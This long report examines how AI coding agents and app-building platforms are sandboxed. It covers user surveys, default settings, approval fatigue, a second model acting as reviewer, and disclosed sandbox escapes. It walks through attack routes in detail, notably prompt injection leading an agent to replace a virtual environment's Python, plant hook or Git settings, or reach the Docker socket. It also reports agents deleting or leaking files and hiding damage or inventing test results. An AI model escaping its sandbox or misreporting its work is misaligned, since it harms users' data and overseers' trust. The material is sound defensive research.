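Around September 2025, Lovable began replacing proprietary platforms with open-source software that it runs itself. That system handled several times its usual load on a day in March 2026 when Lovable was free to use. In April 2026, Catanzaro, whose firm has invested in Modal, still described Lovable as "running on Modal". The podcast's host says Lovable runs mainly on Kubernetes but also on other platforms, so Modal may still handle some of the work.

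*Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* (Royal and Hockin, 2026) lists Lovable among the key customers Google has worked with, which could be misread as saying that Lovable runs on Agent Sandbox. Lovable considered adopting Agent Sandbox on GKE, Google's Kubernetes service, but Grahl says Agent Sandbox isn't ready for platforms that create sandboxes at a very high rate. For example, it sets up a separate network service for every sandbox, which becomes a problem with 100,000 of them. He thinks it works well for thousands.

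Grahl may have given the interview before Google's release in May 2026, so some of his complaints could be out of date. But Royal and Hockin announce a second project, Agent Substrate, partly to get around the limits of Kubernetes' central control system, which suggests that Google sees the same problem.

### How many projects Lovable builds

The podcast's transcript has Grahl saying that Lovable builds "several thousand new projects per day". Every other figure is far higher:

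| Date | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 100,000 new projects a day | Osika (2025), in *One year of Lovable* |
| Mid-2026 | 200,000 a day; 50 million in total | A post from inside Lovable, which Backlist reproduces |
| August 2026 | More than 60 million in total | Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) |
| November 2026 | 1.2 million a week, or about 171,000 a day | Verna (2026), in *How did Lovable grow so fast?* |

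The post with the 50 million figure also mentions $500 million in annual revenue, which Stan (2026), in *Lovable*, reported on June 9, so the post probably dates from around then. As a rough check, if the total grew from 50 million to 60 million projects between June 9 and the funding announcement on August 12, Lovable added an average of about 156,000 projects a day.

The real figure for 2026 is therefore probably between 150,000 and 200,000 a day, and "several thousand" is a slip or a transcription error. But all of these numbers come from Lovable, and a project can be anything from a working business to a single abandoned request.

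### Replit's move in the other direction

Replit used to run Docker containers on Google virtual machines, according to *Inside Replit's New Sandbox Engine, Part 1* (Abdulhussein, 2026). Each sandbox is now a microVM, and containers separate the processes inside it. Replit began the rewrite in November 2025, was using the new system internally by February, and has since moved hundreds of millions of projects to it, by its own account without losing data.

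Abdulhussein cites the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face as a sign that traditional boundaries are no longer enough. The rewrite began eight months before that attack, so the attack can't have been the original reason for it. The company says it wanted to prepare for more autonomous agents, persistent workspaces, and many more sandboxes running at once.

Replit chose Cloud Hypervisor as its virtual machine monitor. It shares components with Firecracker but has more features, including shared folders. It can also attach a disk to a running virtual machine, which mattered a lot to Replit because it can keep generic machines ready and attach a customer's disk when the customer arrives. Grahl says Kubernetes can't add a storage volume to a running pod, so Lovable has to copy the project in from Git.

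Replit's workspaces persist, so the owner does not have to wait for the same packages again. However, a malicious file can also persist anywhere on the disk, whereas Lovable carries only the project's own files over to the next pod. Fly.io has also moved towards longer-lived sandboxes. *Fly's new Sprites.dev addresses both developer sandboxes and API sandboxes* (Willison, 2026) describes a product that keeps its state and can return to a saved checkpoint. Willison is enthusiastic about it and discloses that Fly sponsors some of his work.

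Lovable and Replit both run strangers' code in the cloud, but they moved in opposite directions. This doesn't show that either is wrong, because Replit left ordinary containers, the weakest of the three boundaries for this purpose, while Lovable replaced one strong boundary with another that uses memory more efficiently.

### Bolt, VibeSDK and other builders

Bolt avoids most of these costs by running the project in the user's browser. According to Sacra, Bolt doesn't have to start a remote container for every session, so its main variable cost is the AI model. The saving is presumably smaller in Safari, where Bolt uses a hosted preview.

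Cloudflare's VibeSDK gives each user session its own sandbox, and a returning user gets the same container with their files intact. Singh and colleagues call the environment container-based, which leaves the strength of the isolation unclear, because a provider can run each container inside its own virtual machine or run many on one kernel. Vercel, which makes the vibe-coding platform v0, also sells Vercel Sandbox, a microVM service.

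Emergent, another app builder, uses short-lived Kubernetes pods. Its *Real environments for AI agents and why we bet on Kubernetes* argues that a sandbox with too few features makes the generated app worse. If the agent can't start a real database, it invents data. If it can't run code on a server, it may put the security checks in the browser, where a visitor can bypass them. Emergent is defending its own design, but the argument is plausible, and it implies that the tightest sandbox doesn't always produce the safest app.

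| Platform | Where the code runs during building | Boundary | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable | Mainly its own Kubernetes clusters on Google's cloud | gVisor | The sandbox lasts until the user closes the browser; the project stays in Git |
| Replit | Cloud machines, including some customers' own cloud accounts | A microVM, with containers inside | The workspace persists |
| VibeSDK | Cloudflare | A container-based sandbox | The user returns to the same container |
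| Bolt | The user's browser; a hosted preview in Safari | The browser | The server stops when the tab closes |

Network rules are harder to compare. Royal and Hockin say Agent Sandbox supports a policy that denies all traffic by default. Grahl doesn't say what Lovable's sandboxes may contact, though they need to reach at least the Git store and a source of packages. VibeSDK's published example installs a package from inside the sandbox, and Singh and colleagues describe no limit on outgoing traffic. Modal's default covers credentials. Catanzaro says its sandboxes get none for the customer's other Modal services unless the customer provides them.

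### A different boundary for the finished app

Publishing the bowl shop changes how it is isolated. Lovable (2026) explains that published apps run in V8 isolates on workerd, the open-source program behind Cloudflare's hosting. One shared program receives each request, checks access, and passes it to the right app's isolate.

Isolates make it affordable to host millions of apps that few people visit. Starting an isolate takes between 4 milliseconds and about a second, depending on how much code the app has, and later requests reuse it. But the published shop, which handles real orders, depends on the JavaScript engine to keep it separate from other customers' apps. A user who reads that Lovable runs code in gVisor would wrongly assume that gVisor also isolates the published shop.

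Lovable moved its own website to the same system in 2026 and ran into the memory limit. When an isolate exceeds the limit, the runtime kills it, and every request it is handling fails. During the move, isolates served fewer than ten requests on average before being killed. A small addition of data then pushed the error rate to around 50 percent, and the outage lasted 11 minutes. The limit worked as intended, but it stops legitimate programs that use too much memory as well as hostile ones.

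VibeSDK also separates building from publishing. It copies the finished app into a second sandbox used only for deployment and publishes it from there as an isolated Worker, Cloudflare's unit for hosted code.

### Pools of ready sandboxes

A warm pool is a stock of sandboxes that a platform starts before users request them. Lovable built its pool with a Kubernetes deployment, a standard feature that keeps a set number of identical pods running. When a user needs a sandbox, Lovable removes the labels that tie one pod to the deployment. Kubernetes then starts a replacement, while the detached pod keeps running for the user. This worked until the spring of 2026, when Lovable's growth began to cause errors in the part of Kubernetes that counts the pods.

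The pool must hold enough sandboxes to meet demand while replacements are being prepared. Feedbagel's *How Lovable's Infrastructure Team Debugged Kubernetes Networking Errors* gives Lovable's peak-hour rate as more than 50 new sandboxes a second. Grahl says that Lovable's network software could take up to 30 seconds to make a new pod reachable. At 50 sandboxes a second, a 30-second delay requires at least 1,500 in reserve, while a half-second delay would require 25. Sudden bursts, which Grahl says sometimes reach a few hundred a second, would raise both numbers.

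Idle sandboxes still cost money. Grahl believes the memory Lovable reclaims through gVisor offsets the cost of the pool, but he gives no hourly price for either. Google offers a cheaper reserve of suspended machines that can refill the pool. It can also suspend a sandbox when its user is inactive and resume it within seconds. Suspending inactive sandboxes could suit Lovable's 24-hour sessions, as long as the preview can reconnect.

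### Start-up time against the user's own pace

Companies that sell sandboxes compete on startup time. Huici's *The Ten-Millisecond Agent* claims that Unikraft's sandboxes start in about 10 milliseconds, each with its own hardware boundary. The developers of CubeSandbox, an open-source microVM service on HN Showcase, claim startup in less than 60 milliseconds.

Grahl thinks this race to start sandboxes faster matters little for Lovable, and his figures support that. A browser takes perhaps 200 to 500 milliseconds to draw the page, and the user then spends a couple of seconds typing. The sandbox can start during that time, so cutting its startup from 70 milliseconds, a typical figure he gives for Firecracker, to 10 doesn't shorten the user's wait. With a new project, the user also has to wait for the model to write some code.

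Someone returning to an existing project may want to see it at once and will notice the wait, most of which comes from fetching the files, installing the packages and starting the server. Grahl says skipping the installation can save minutes in the largest projects. Lovable has tried putting common packages in the image that every sandbox starts from, as well as several kinds of snapshot. It also stores images on each machine in advance, which avoids 85 to 90 percent of the download and saves at least a few hundred milliseconds.

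Lovable says it is also moving previews to OJ, a development server that starts them several times faster. Gooding (2026), in *Lovable's OJ Rewrites Vite's Dev Server in Rust*, reports that OJ uses less memory as well. Because OJ is a rewrite of Vite's server, Lovable will have to check whether it has the flaws that researchers found in Vite.

Some platform developers care more about latency. Sahu (2025), in *How I built a dev server entirely in the browser*, writes that "every millisecond of latency breaks the magic" when a tool streams code into a preview. He replaced his earlier sandbox for RapidNative, a mobile app builder, with a dev server that runs in the browser. His main concern is how quickly the preview updates after each change, which a faster virtual machine start wouldn't improve.

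Fast starts help a platform that creates a new sandbox for every command or request, because the startup delay recurs many times in one build. They also let a platform keep fewer sandboxes ready in advance, which saves money even when users notice no difference.

### What the published measurements cover

The figures below measure different things, so they don't form a ranking.

| Cost | Published figure | Conditions |
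|---|---|---|
| Getting a sandbox from Google's warm pool | 90 percent within 200 milliseconds | Agent Sandbox on GKE, which can allocate 300 a second per cluster; May 2026 |
| Starting a sandbox at Modal | Median under half a second, with a long tail | A test that created a million sandboxes in under a minute |
| Starting a CubeSandbox microVM | Under 60 milliseconds | The developers' claim |
| Creating an imitation Linux environment for RapidNative | 0.58 milliseconds on average | Inside a running Node.js process; no native Linux programs |
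| Memory per CubeSandbox microVM | Under 5 MB | More than 2,000 on a machine with 96 virtual processors |
| Installing packages under gVisor at Lovable | Up to five times as long | Bun, in the worst case; June 2026 |

The Modal result comes from *Scaling to 1 million concurrent sandboxes in seconds*, by Weld and Adams, who built the system they tested. They attribute much of the long tail of start times to many sandboxes starting on one machine and competing for the same parts of its kernel and network. Before they changed the network setup, some sandboxes took tens of seconds to start, a delay that testing a single sandbox on an idle machine would have missed.

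CubeSandbox's figure of 5 MB of memory can't include a working app, because Node.js alone uses several times that before loading any of the app's code. The claim of 2,000 sandboxes per machine also depends on most of them being idle. If each used 16 processors while installing packages, as Lovable's can, six would occupy the whole machine.

RapidNative's figure is so low because no new machine, kernel or process has to start. RapidNative's *We kept the shell and left the VM anyway* acknowledges that the environment imitates Linux and can't run programs compiled for it.

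Packing more sandboxes onto a machine makes each one cheaper, but an escape could then affect more of them. Catanzaro says one virtual machine at Modal can host hundreds of sandboxes. Code that broke through gVisor and then took over the virtual machine's kernel could reach all of them.

### What a customer can't check

Stan reports that, by Lovable's own count, 80 percent of its builders are non-technical. Even an expert couldn't confirm from these accounts that a particular sandbox has the boundary the company describes. If an engineer using Agent Sandbox wrote a template without the line that selects gVisor or Kata, the pods could start as ordinary containers, and the preview would look the same.

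Configuration errors happen even on well-run platforms. Grahl describes a couple of weeks when Lovable's network sometimes dropped data under heavy load. Engineers had switched encryption between machines on and off, which left different parts of the network with different packet sizes. They looked for the fault because users complained about reliability, whereas an egress rule that permits too much produces no complaints.

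Companies also choose when to disclose flaws, and some never disclose them. A platform with no published vulnerabilities may have a sound design, or few outside researchers may have examined it. Grahl told the Kubernetes Podcast that nobody can ever truly know that everything is isolated. Lovable looks for unusual behaviour and runs penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in. A customer would learn more from the scope and results of those tests than from the name of the sandbox.

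## Why generated code still runs with full user privileges: surveys and field data

Customers of a cloud platform have to rely on the provider's claims about its sandbox, but people who run an agent on their own laptop can check for one. Many tools leave users to set up a sandbox themselves, so often there is none. Commands then run with the user's own permissions, which NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* describes as an often overlooked risk of coding agents.

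Most published data come from programmers who use Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, or Cursor, a code editor with its own agent. A desktop vibe-coding platform such as Dyad also runs commands under the user's own account, but its users are less likely to understand them. If programmers have trouble with sandboxes and approval prompts, non-programmers will probably have more.

### Who uses a sandbox, and why others don't

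Prasakis surveyed 80 people about coding agents before building SideKernel and published the results in October 2026. Of the 68 who used agents, 26 (38.2 percent) ran them in a sandbox, 7 (10.3 percent) had stopped doing so, and 35 (51.5 percent) never had. Docker Sandboxes was the most popular choice among current sandbox users (12 people), followed by full virtual machines (9). Two people kept a separate computer for their agents.

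The 35 who had never used a sandbox could give more than one reason. Twenty-one had never considered using one, and 11 didn't know of any good options. Nine thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort for their work, 7 considered their agent's built-in sandboxing sufficient, and 4 had looked into sandboxes and found them too difficult.

An easier installer would therefore win over few of these people, since most never tried to install a sandbox. A sandbox that was on by default could reach them. Six of the seven former users, however, said the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Seven people are too few to prove anything, but difficulty seems to make people quit sandboxes more often than it stops them from starting.

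Choosing a sandbox is also hard for people who do consider using one. Willison (2026) complains that sandboxes rarely come with thorough documentation, so it is hard to know how far to trust them.

The headline figure is less certain because 7 of the 68 people relied on built-in sandboxing. If all seven had a working sandbox, the share of protected users would rise from 38.2 to 48.5 percent. But 59 of the 68 used Claude Code, whose sandbox is off unless the user turns it on, so some of the seven may have been wrong to think they were protected.

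Current and former users, 33 people in all, reported these difficulties:

| Difficulty | People |
|---|---|
| Setting up personal settings, tools and logins from scratch | 8 |
| Getting ports and networking to work | 8 |
| Sharing files with the host | 7 |
| Managing several sandboxes | 5 |
| Installing the sandbox | 5 |
| Slowness | 4 |
| Crashes | 3 |
| A different operating system inside, such as Linux on a Mac | 3 |
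| Tools from the host that don't work inside | 2 |

The three most common complaints are about the user's logins, network and files, which a sandbox deliberately keeps from the code. A better product can make exceptions easier to grant, but each exception gives the code more access. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

Prasakis rightly calls the results anecdotal. He recruited respondents through his own professional network, a startup community in Zurich, and Georgia Tech's course forum and chat channels. A third of the agent users worked in security, and he expects sandbox use among programmers in general to be significantly lower than 38.2 percent. He also wrote the answer choices, which can steer respondents. Even a random sample of 68 people would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The survey is decent evidence that many skilled people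 run agents without a sandbox, but it doesn't give a reliable rate.

### Five sandboxes and 23 tests

Prasakis then compared SideKernel with its competitors. He began with 22 products and kept those that ran locally on a Mac, offered a command line and used a microVM. Six qualified, but one of them, VibeBox, wouldn't work on either of the two Macs he tried. He turned the three commonest groups of complaints into 23 tests:

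| Product | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5 tests) | Setup (9 tests) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

A product passes a test if it has a documented, built-in way to do the task, however awkward. For example, the three lowest-scoring products forward a port only if the user names it before the sandbox starts, which is hard when the agent hasn't yet chosen a port for the app. SideKernel forwards new ports automatically. Prasakis acknowledges that this also lets a malicious agent offer a harmful service on the user's machine.

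Docker Sandboxes was the only product that listed the sites the agent had contacted and could store the user's own secrets outside the sandbox. SideKernel was the only one that let users paste images into Claude Code or reuse their existing Claude login. It can block all network traffic except to Anthropic's servers, but unlike the other four, it can't allow a chosen list of other sites.

In testing, none of the five products notified programs inside the sandbox when a user edited a shared file on the host. This matters for live previews because a development server that relies on such notifications wouldn't reload the app after an edit made in the user's ordinary editor.

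Prasakis chose the tests, ran them and built one of the two winners. He limited the bias by fixing the pass criteria in advance, but every test has equal weight, so pasting a picture counts as much as blocking internet access. The scores measure convenience and don't show which product protects the user best. SideKernel hasn't had a formal security review.

### What the tools do by default

If most people never consider a sandbox, the tool's default settings determine whether they have one. The comparison below draws on the vendors' documentation, except for the rows on Google's Gemini CLI, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenCode, which come from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026). WSL2 is a Linux environment that runs inside Windows.

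| Tool | Sandbox for shell commands | By operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off until the user turns it on | Seatbelt on macOS; bubblewrap on Linux and WSL2, which the user may have to install; none on Windows itself |
| Codex | On, with no network access | Seatbelt on macOS; Landlock on Linux; a native sandbox on Windows |
| Cursor | On | Seatbelt on macOS; Landlock and seccomp on Linux; the Linux version inside WSL2 on Windows |
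| Gemini CLI | Off until the user turns it on | Runs in Docker, which the user has to install |
| Copilot in Visual Studio Code | Off until the user turns it on | Bubblewrap on Linux |
| OpenCode | None | None |
| Zed, a code editor | On, with no network access | Seatbelt on macOS; bubblewrap on Linux; WSL on Windows, with none in other Windows shells |

A popular local agent can run in a sandbox by default, as Codex does. OpenAI typically limits it to the current workspace and adds an approval policy for actions that need more access. Zed similarly blocks writes outside the project. Its agent can request temporary extra permissions if it gives a reason, but it can never request write access to the folder where Git keeps its data, because programs placed there could later run outside the sandbox.

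Windows users have the fewest options. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland explain in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that most Windows sandboxing features suit browsers and don't support general programming tools. Cursor therefore runs its Linux sandbox in WSL2 while it works with Microsoft on something better. OpenAI does offer a native Windows sandbox, so building one is difficult but possible.

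Turning on a sandbox doesn't guarantee that commands run inside it. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, because a package is missing or the system doesn't support it, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. This can happen on recent versions of Ubuntu, whose security policy stops bubblewrap from creating the isolation it needs until an administrator adds an exception. Users who know about the setting can make Claude Code refuse to start instead.

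The sandbox also restricts only shell commands. The agent's own file and web tools follow separate permission rules, while hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) and local MCP servers (helper programs that give the agent more tools) run with the user's full access. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore warns that this sandbox alone isn't sufficient for fully unattended work, and recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar boundary. This fuller protection takes more work to set up. The guide rates the effort as minimal or low for the shell sandbox, medium to high for a custom container, and high for a virtual machine.

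Several tools allow a command that fails inside the sandbox to be run again outside it. Claude can ask to do this, and in the mode that skips permission checks, the rerun happens without a prompt. A rule that permits a command in general also permits the rerun. Zhong and colleagues found that frequent requests to run commands outside the sandbox lead people to turn it off completely.

Betts and colleagues report that about a third of Cursor requests on supported systems run with the sandbox. They don't explain why the rest run without it. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* mentions an option to approve every action by hand, which may be one reason.

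### Approval prompts in place of a boundary

Claude Code launched with approval prompts as its main protection. It could read files freely but had to ask before writing, running commands or using the network. Anthropic considered this workable because the typical user was a programmer who could read a command and judge the risk. Approval fatigue, in which people stop reading the prompts because there are so many, appeared within weeks.

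By May 2026, Anthropic had reported that users approved roughly 93 percent of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. They may read plans more carefully, or have more opinions about plans than about commands.

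An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives stronger evidence. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once per session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

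That decline is consistent with fatigue, although people who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers were also working in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than on their own computers. Even so, a safeguard that misses more than four in five obvious dangers is a poor substitute for a sandbox, and it would presumably work no better for people who can't read commands.

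Many users also stop the prompts from appearing. Anthropic found that 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission checks. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written at least one rule that pre-approves certain shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5 percent allow any command and another 43 percent allow a whole programming language, such as Python. Allowing a whole language is nearly as broad as allowing any command, because a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can.

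It is unclear whether the 5 and 43 percent are shares of all users or only of those who have written rules. About 48 percent of all users have given the agent nearly unrestricted shell access in the first case, and about 24 percent in the second. Either share is large for a setting that removes most of the protection.

Public code repositories are less useful for this question. Rashidi describes a collection of 1,709 command denylists from GitHub, which shows how people try to restrict their agents but not how many impose no restrictions. Counting permissive settings would also miss many cases, because Claude Code ignores an instruction to bypass permissions if it comes from a project's own settings files. People who want that mode set it in personal files, which they have no reason to publish.

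Sandboxes can reduce permission prompts because the tool doesn't need to ask about commands that stay within the boundary. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84 percent in its internal use. Betts and colleagues report that sandboxed agents in Cursor stop 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones. The two figures measure different things among different people, so they don't show that Anthropic's sandbox works better. Both suggest that isolation can save users time, which is probably a more persuasive argument than security for people who think a sandbox isn't worth the effort.

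### A second model as the reviewer

Anthropic has since replaced most permission prompts with auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on August 14, 2026. Later versions extended it to every plan, according to Anthropic's guide to permission modes.

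Auto mode blocked 937 of the experiment's 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent, far more than the testers did. The testers caught only six that it missed, and 110 got past both. In separate tests with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the reviewing model missed 12 percent at first and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people who work on riskier systems may prefer to approve actions themselves. Another AI model judged the severity of the harm.

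Auto mode improves on permission prompts that users often don't read, but the code still runs with the same privileges. If the reviewing model approves a package installation and the sandbox is off, the package's install script can still open the user's SSH key. By default, Claude Code currently enables the automatic reviewer but not the sandbox. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that the reviewer is not an isolation boundary.

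### What 290 reports of misuse show

To study what happens when these protections fail, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which coding agents misused their access to files. The reports cover 13 frameworks (the programs that carry out a model's commands), and 205 of the reports come from GitHub's issue pages. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Codex for 61, which may simply reflect how many people use them. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label the whole set, and then reviewed its work.

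Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 point out a weakness. Among the first two groups, 44 percent involve overwritten or altered files, 39 percent deletions, and 17 percent leaked secrets. In 42 percent, the harm reached beyond the project folder. Where the outcome is known, 40 percent of cases led to permanent loss of at least some data, and 31 percent were easy to repair.

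Asking an agent whether everything went well is a weak check, because agents often don't report their own mistakes. In 68 percent of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In another 11 percent, it gave a false account, such as invented test results. Most people noticed the damage at once, but 10 percent discovered it only later.

Some reports had more than one cause. The model made a mistake or followed a malicious instruction in 168 reports, the framework's protections failed or didn't fit the task in 218, and the user's approval played a part in 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had allowed actions to run without asking first. In 31, the approval prompt left out information the user needed, such as the effects of a setup script it named.

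Zhong and colleagues conclude that people must choose between constantly approving an agent's actions, which defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, and giving it unrestricted access, which risks serious harm. Sandboxes should offer a third option, but 41 reports describe sandboxes poorly suited to the work. Some blocked legitimate tests and builds, and others let the agent delete the project or leak keys the user had shared with the sandbox.

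The reports don't show how often harm occurs, and they probably underrepresent theft of secrets, which victims may never notice. They are more useful for seeing how protections fail. Many of the failures involve the framework, which suggests that a better model alone wouldn't solve the problem.

### A file system that asks about files

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits between the agent and all the computer's files. When a command changes a file, YoloFS saves the new contents separately and leaves the original unchanged. The agent's programs use a map in memory to find the current version of each file. When the work is finished, the user sees a list of everything the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and the user, not the agent, decides whether to keep the changes.

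YoloFS also keeps a journal of changes and marks where each command ends, so the agent can see what a single command did and return to the state before it. Systems that save each state as another layer get slower as layers are added, because finding a file may mean searching all of them. YoloFS avoids this by keeping a single map of the current state and leaving the history in the journal.

YoloFS has to block unwanted reads of secrets in advance because a read can't be undone. By default, it prompts the user before the agent's programs access the home folder. If an install script tries to open the user's SSH key, the prompt names that file instead of an ordinary-looking installation command. This is much easier to judge, though some users of vibe-coding platforms won't know what an SSH key is.

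Agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject them at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 percent of the time, the same as without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less. YoloFS doesn't limit network access, so it would need a separate egress filter. It also works only on Linux, while many people build on Macs or Windows.

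### How well each explanation holds up

Operating systems assign rights by user account, so generated code runs with the user's full privileges unless someone adds a sandbox. That doesn't explain why the sandbox is missing, since on the same Mac and under the same user account, Codex starts with a sandbox and Claude Code starts without one. The operating system is a better explanation on Windows, where three of the vendors above have no native sandbox.

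Money is another possible reason. Running code locally saves a vendor from renting machines, as Lovable does, which helps explain why some products use the customer's computer. It doesn't explain the missing sandbox, because Seatbelt and Landlock also run on the customer's computer. The vendor does have to pay for engineering and support. Cursor spent three months introducing its sandbox on three operating systems, and its engineers had to stop the agent from repeating commands that the sandbox had blocked. But vendors also put effort into weaker protections. Copilot's command filter has 122 rules in about 5,600 lines of code, while its sandbox is off by default. None of these companies says that cost was the deciding factor.

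Compatibility problems are a better-supported explanation. The survey's respondents complained about logins, ports and files, and the misuse reports describe sandboxes that broke builds. Cursor rejected Apple's App Sandbox because it would have had to sign every program the agent might run, containers because they run only Linux programs, and virtual machines because they start too slowly and take too much memory. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Sandboxing* listed Docker among the tools that didn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and suggested running it outside. These difficulties explain why local sandboxes have so many exceptions, but a sandbox is still practical as a default. Codex, Cursor and Zed all start with one and let the agent ask for more access.

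The default setting probably matters most. Non-users most often said they had never considered a sandbox, so the default determines whether their code runs in one. Approval prompts make it easier for a vendor to leave the sandbox off, because the user still appears to be in control. A vendor could test how much the default matters by turning the sandbox on for a random half of its new users and counting how many turn it off.

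Defaults matter even more on desktop vibe-coding platforms. Dyad's container mode, for example, is optional, so it protects only users who find it and turn it on. Someone who wants a to-do list app and has never heard of containers is unlikely to do that.

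## Vulnerability reports: how sandboxes have failed

A sandbox that is on by default helps only if code can't get around it. Security researchers look for ways around a product's sandbox and report them to the vendor, usually publishing their findings once the vendor has had time to respond. Such a report proves that a bypass existed in a particular version, but not whether or how often attackers used it.

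Most of the reports below concern agents that run on a laptop, where researchers can install the product and examine how it works. They can't do that with the sandboxes behind a hosted builder such as Lovable.

### A permitted file that another program runs

In July 2026, Pillar Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, published seven findings about Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and two Google products, Gemini CLI and the code editor Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) explains that in almost every case the agent could get around the sandbox without breaking it, just by writing something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run or treat as safe.

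One of the Cursor flaws shows how this works. Suppose the bowl shop's owner asks Cursor for a Python program that calculates postage. Python projects often keep their own copy of Python and their packages in a folder called a virtual environment. The folder is part of the workspace, so the agent may write there, as it must to install packages. Cursor also uses a Python extension from Microsoft, which runs outside the sandbox. When the extension looks for the project's copy of Python, it runs that copy.

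If the agent reads a web page that contains a prompt injection, it may follow an instruction to replace the copy of Python with another program. The sandbox would allow this because the agent has permission to write there. The extension would then run the new program with the owner's full privileges, allowing it to change files outside the workspace and start other applications.

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73217* (2026), an advisory dated August 11, describes a flaw in Cursor on macOS that affected the mode that runs commands automatically inside the sandbox. The flaw has a severity score of 7.7 out of 10, and Cursor fixed it in version 3.1.2.

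Three more of Pillar's findings follow the same pattern. Cursor ran hooks from a settings file in the workspace without asking the user to approve them separately. Vulners' *CVE-2026-48124 Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via Claude hook configuration* notes that either a malicious project or the agent could supply that file. Cursor's Git support also ran a command named in a project's Git settings. The sandbox protected those settings at their usual location, but Git allows a project to keep them elsewhere. Cursor fixed both flaws in version 3.0.0. In Antigravity, the agent could write a task file that the editor later ran automatically, even in Secure Mode.

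Sometimes the trusted program is part of the agent. Vulners' *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP Claude Code* describes a flaw in which sandboxed code could create a symbolic link pointing outside the workspace. Claude Code's main process, which runs outside the sandbox, followed the link when it wrote a file.

Cohen and colleagues go too far when they conclude that an agent able to write the future inputs of other systems "was never sandboxed in the first place", because Cursor's sandbox still stops a crude install script from directly overwriting a file in the owner's home folder. But the sandbox's real boundary includes every outside program that acts on the workspace, and a programmer's laptop may have dozens of them.

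A vendor can stop the agent from writing files that other programs run, sandbox those programs too, or ask the user before those programs run anything new. Blocking the writes is difficult when the agent needs to install packages in the folder that holds those files. Sandboxing the other programs is more thorough, but many are other companies' extensions, written to run with full access.

Cohen and colleagues suggest recording whether each file came from the user, the original project or the agent, so that a tool can treat the agent's files as less trustworthy. This could work well for a programmer who lets an agent edit part of a project, but it would help less on a vibe-coding platform, where the agent writes nearly everything.

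Cloud platforms can make the same mistake on their own machines. A publishing service might read the bowl shop's build settings and run the commands in them outside the sandbox, where they can access the platform's keys. VibeSDK's second sandbox for deployment is a sensible precaution against this.

### What the policy overlooked

Antigravity's Seatbelt profile on macOS was also a denylist, which allowed everything it didn't specifically forbid. Pillar's researchers found operating system features missing from the list, some of which let code run outside the sandbox. Cohen and colleagues argue that agents make denylists even weaker, because an attacker who controls the agent can use it to try one approach after another from the inside.

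Codex let some commands run without approval because they appeared only to read information. One was `git show`, which displays a saved change to a project. But some arguments make Git commands write files or start other programs, and Codex didn't account for them. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty for a high-severity flaw.

*The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, January 2026) reported an earlier Cursor vulnerability, CVE-2026-22708. Cursor trusted some commands built into the shell even when the user's list of permitted commands was empty. These commands could change environment variables, which altered what other commands did. A user could carefully read and approve a harmless-looking Git command and still run an attacker's code.

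These cases make approval prompts look weaker than the fatigue figures alone do. A person can judge only the text on the screen, but a command's effect also depends on its settings, its environment and the folder it runs in.

### Docker outside the sandbox

Docker Desktop, which many programmers have on their laptops, runs a background service with broad access to the user's files. Other programs control this service through a socket, a local communication channel. An agent that can reach the socket can use the service to do things its sandbox forbids.

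*The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes the same flaw in Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI. All three avoided Antigravity's mistake by using Seatbelt policies that deny access by default. These policies restricted the agent's own processes, but not what Docker would do for them.

Cursor agreed that this was a high-severity flaw and fixed it. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational and declined to issue a CVE number. It argued that its current permission system blocks such sockets unless the user's profile explicitly allows them. The Gemini CLI team didn't consider the behaviour a bug, because the documentation already described the risk.

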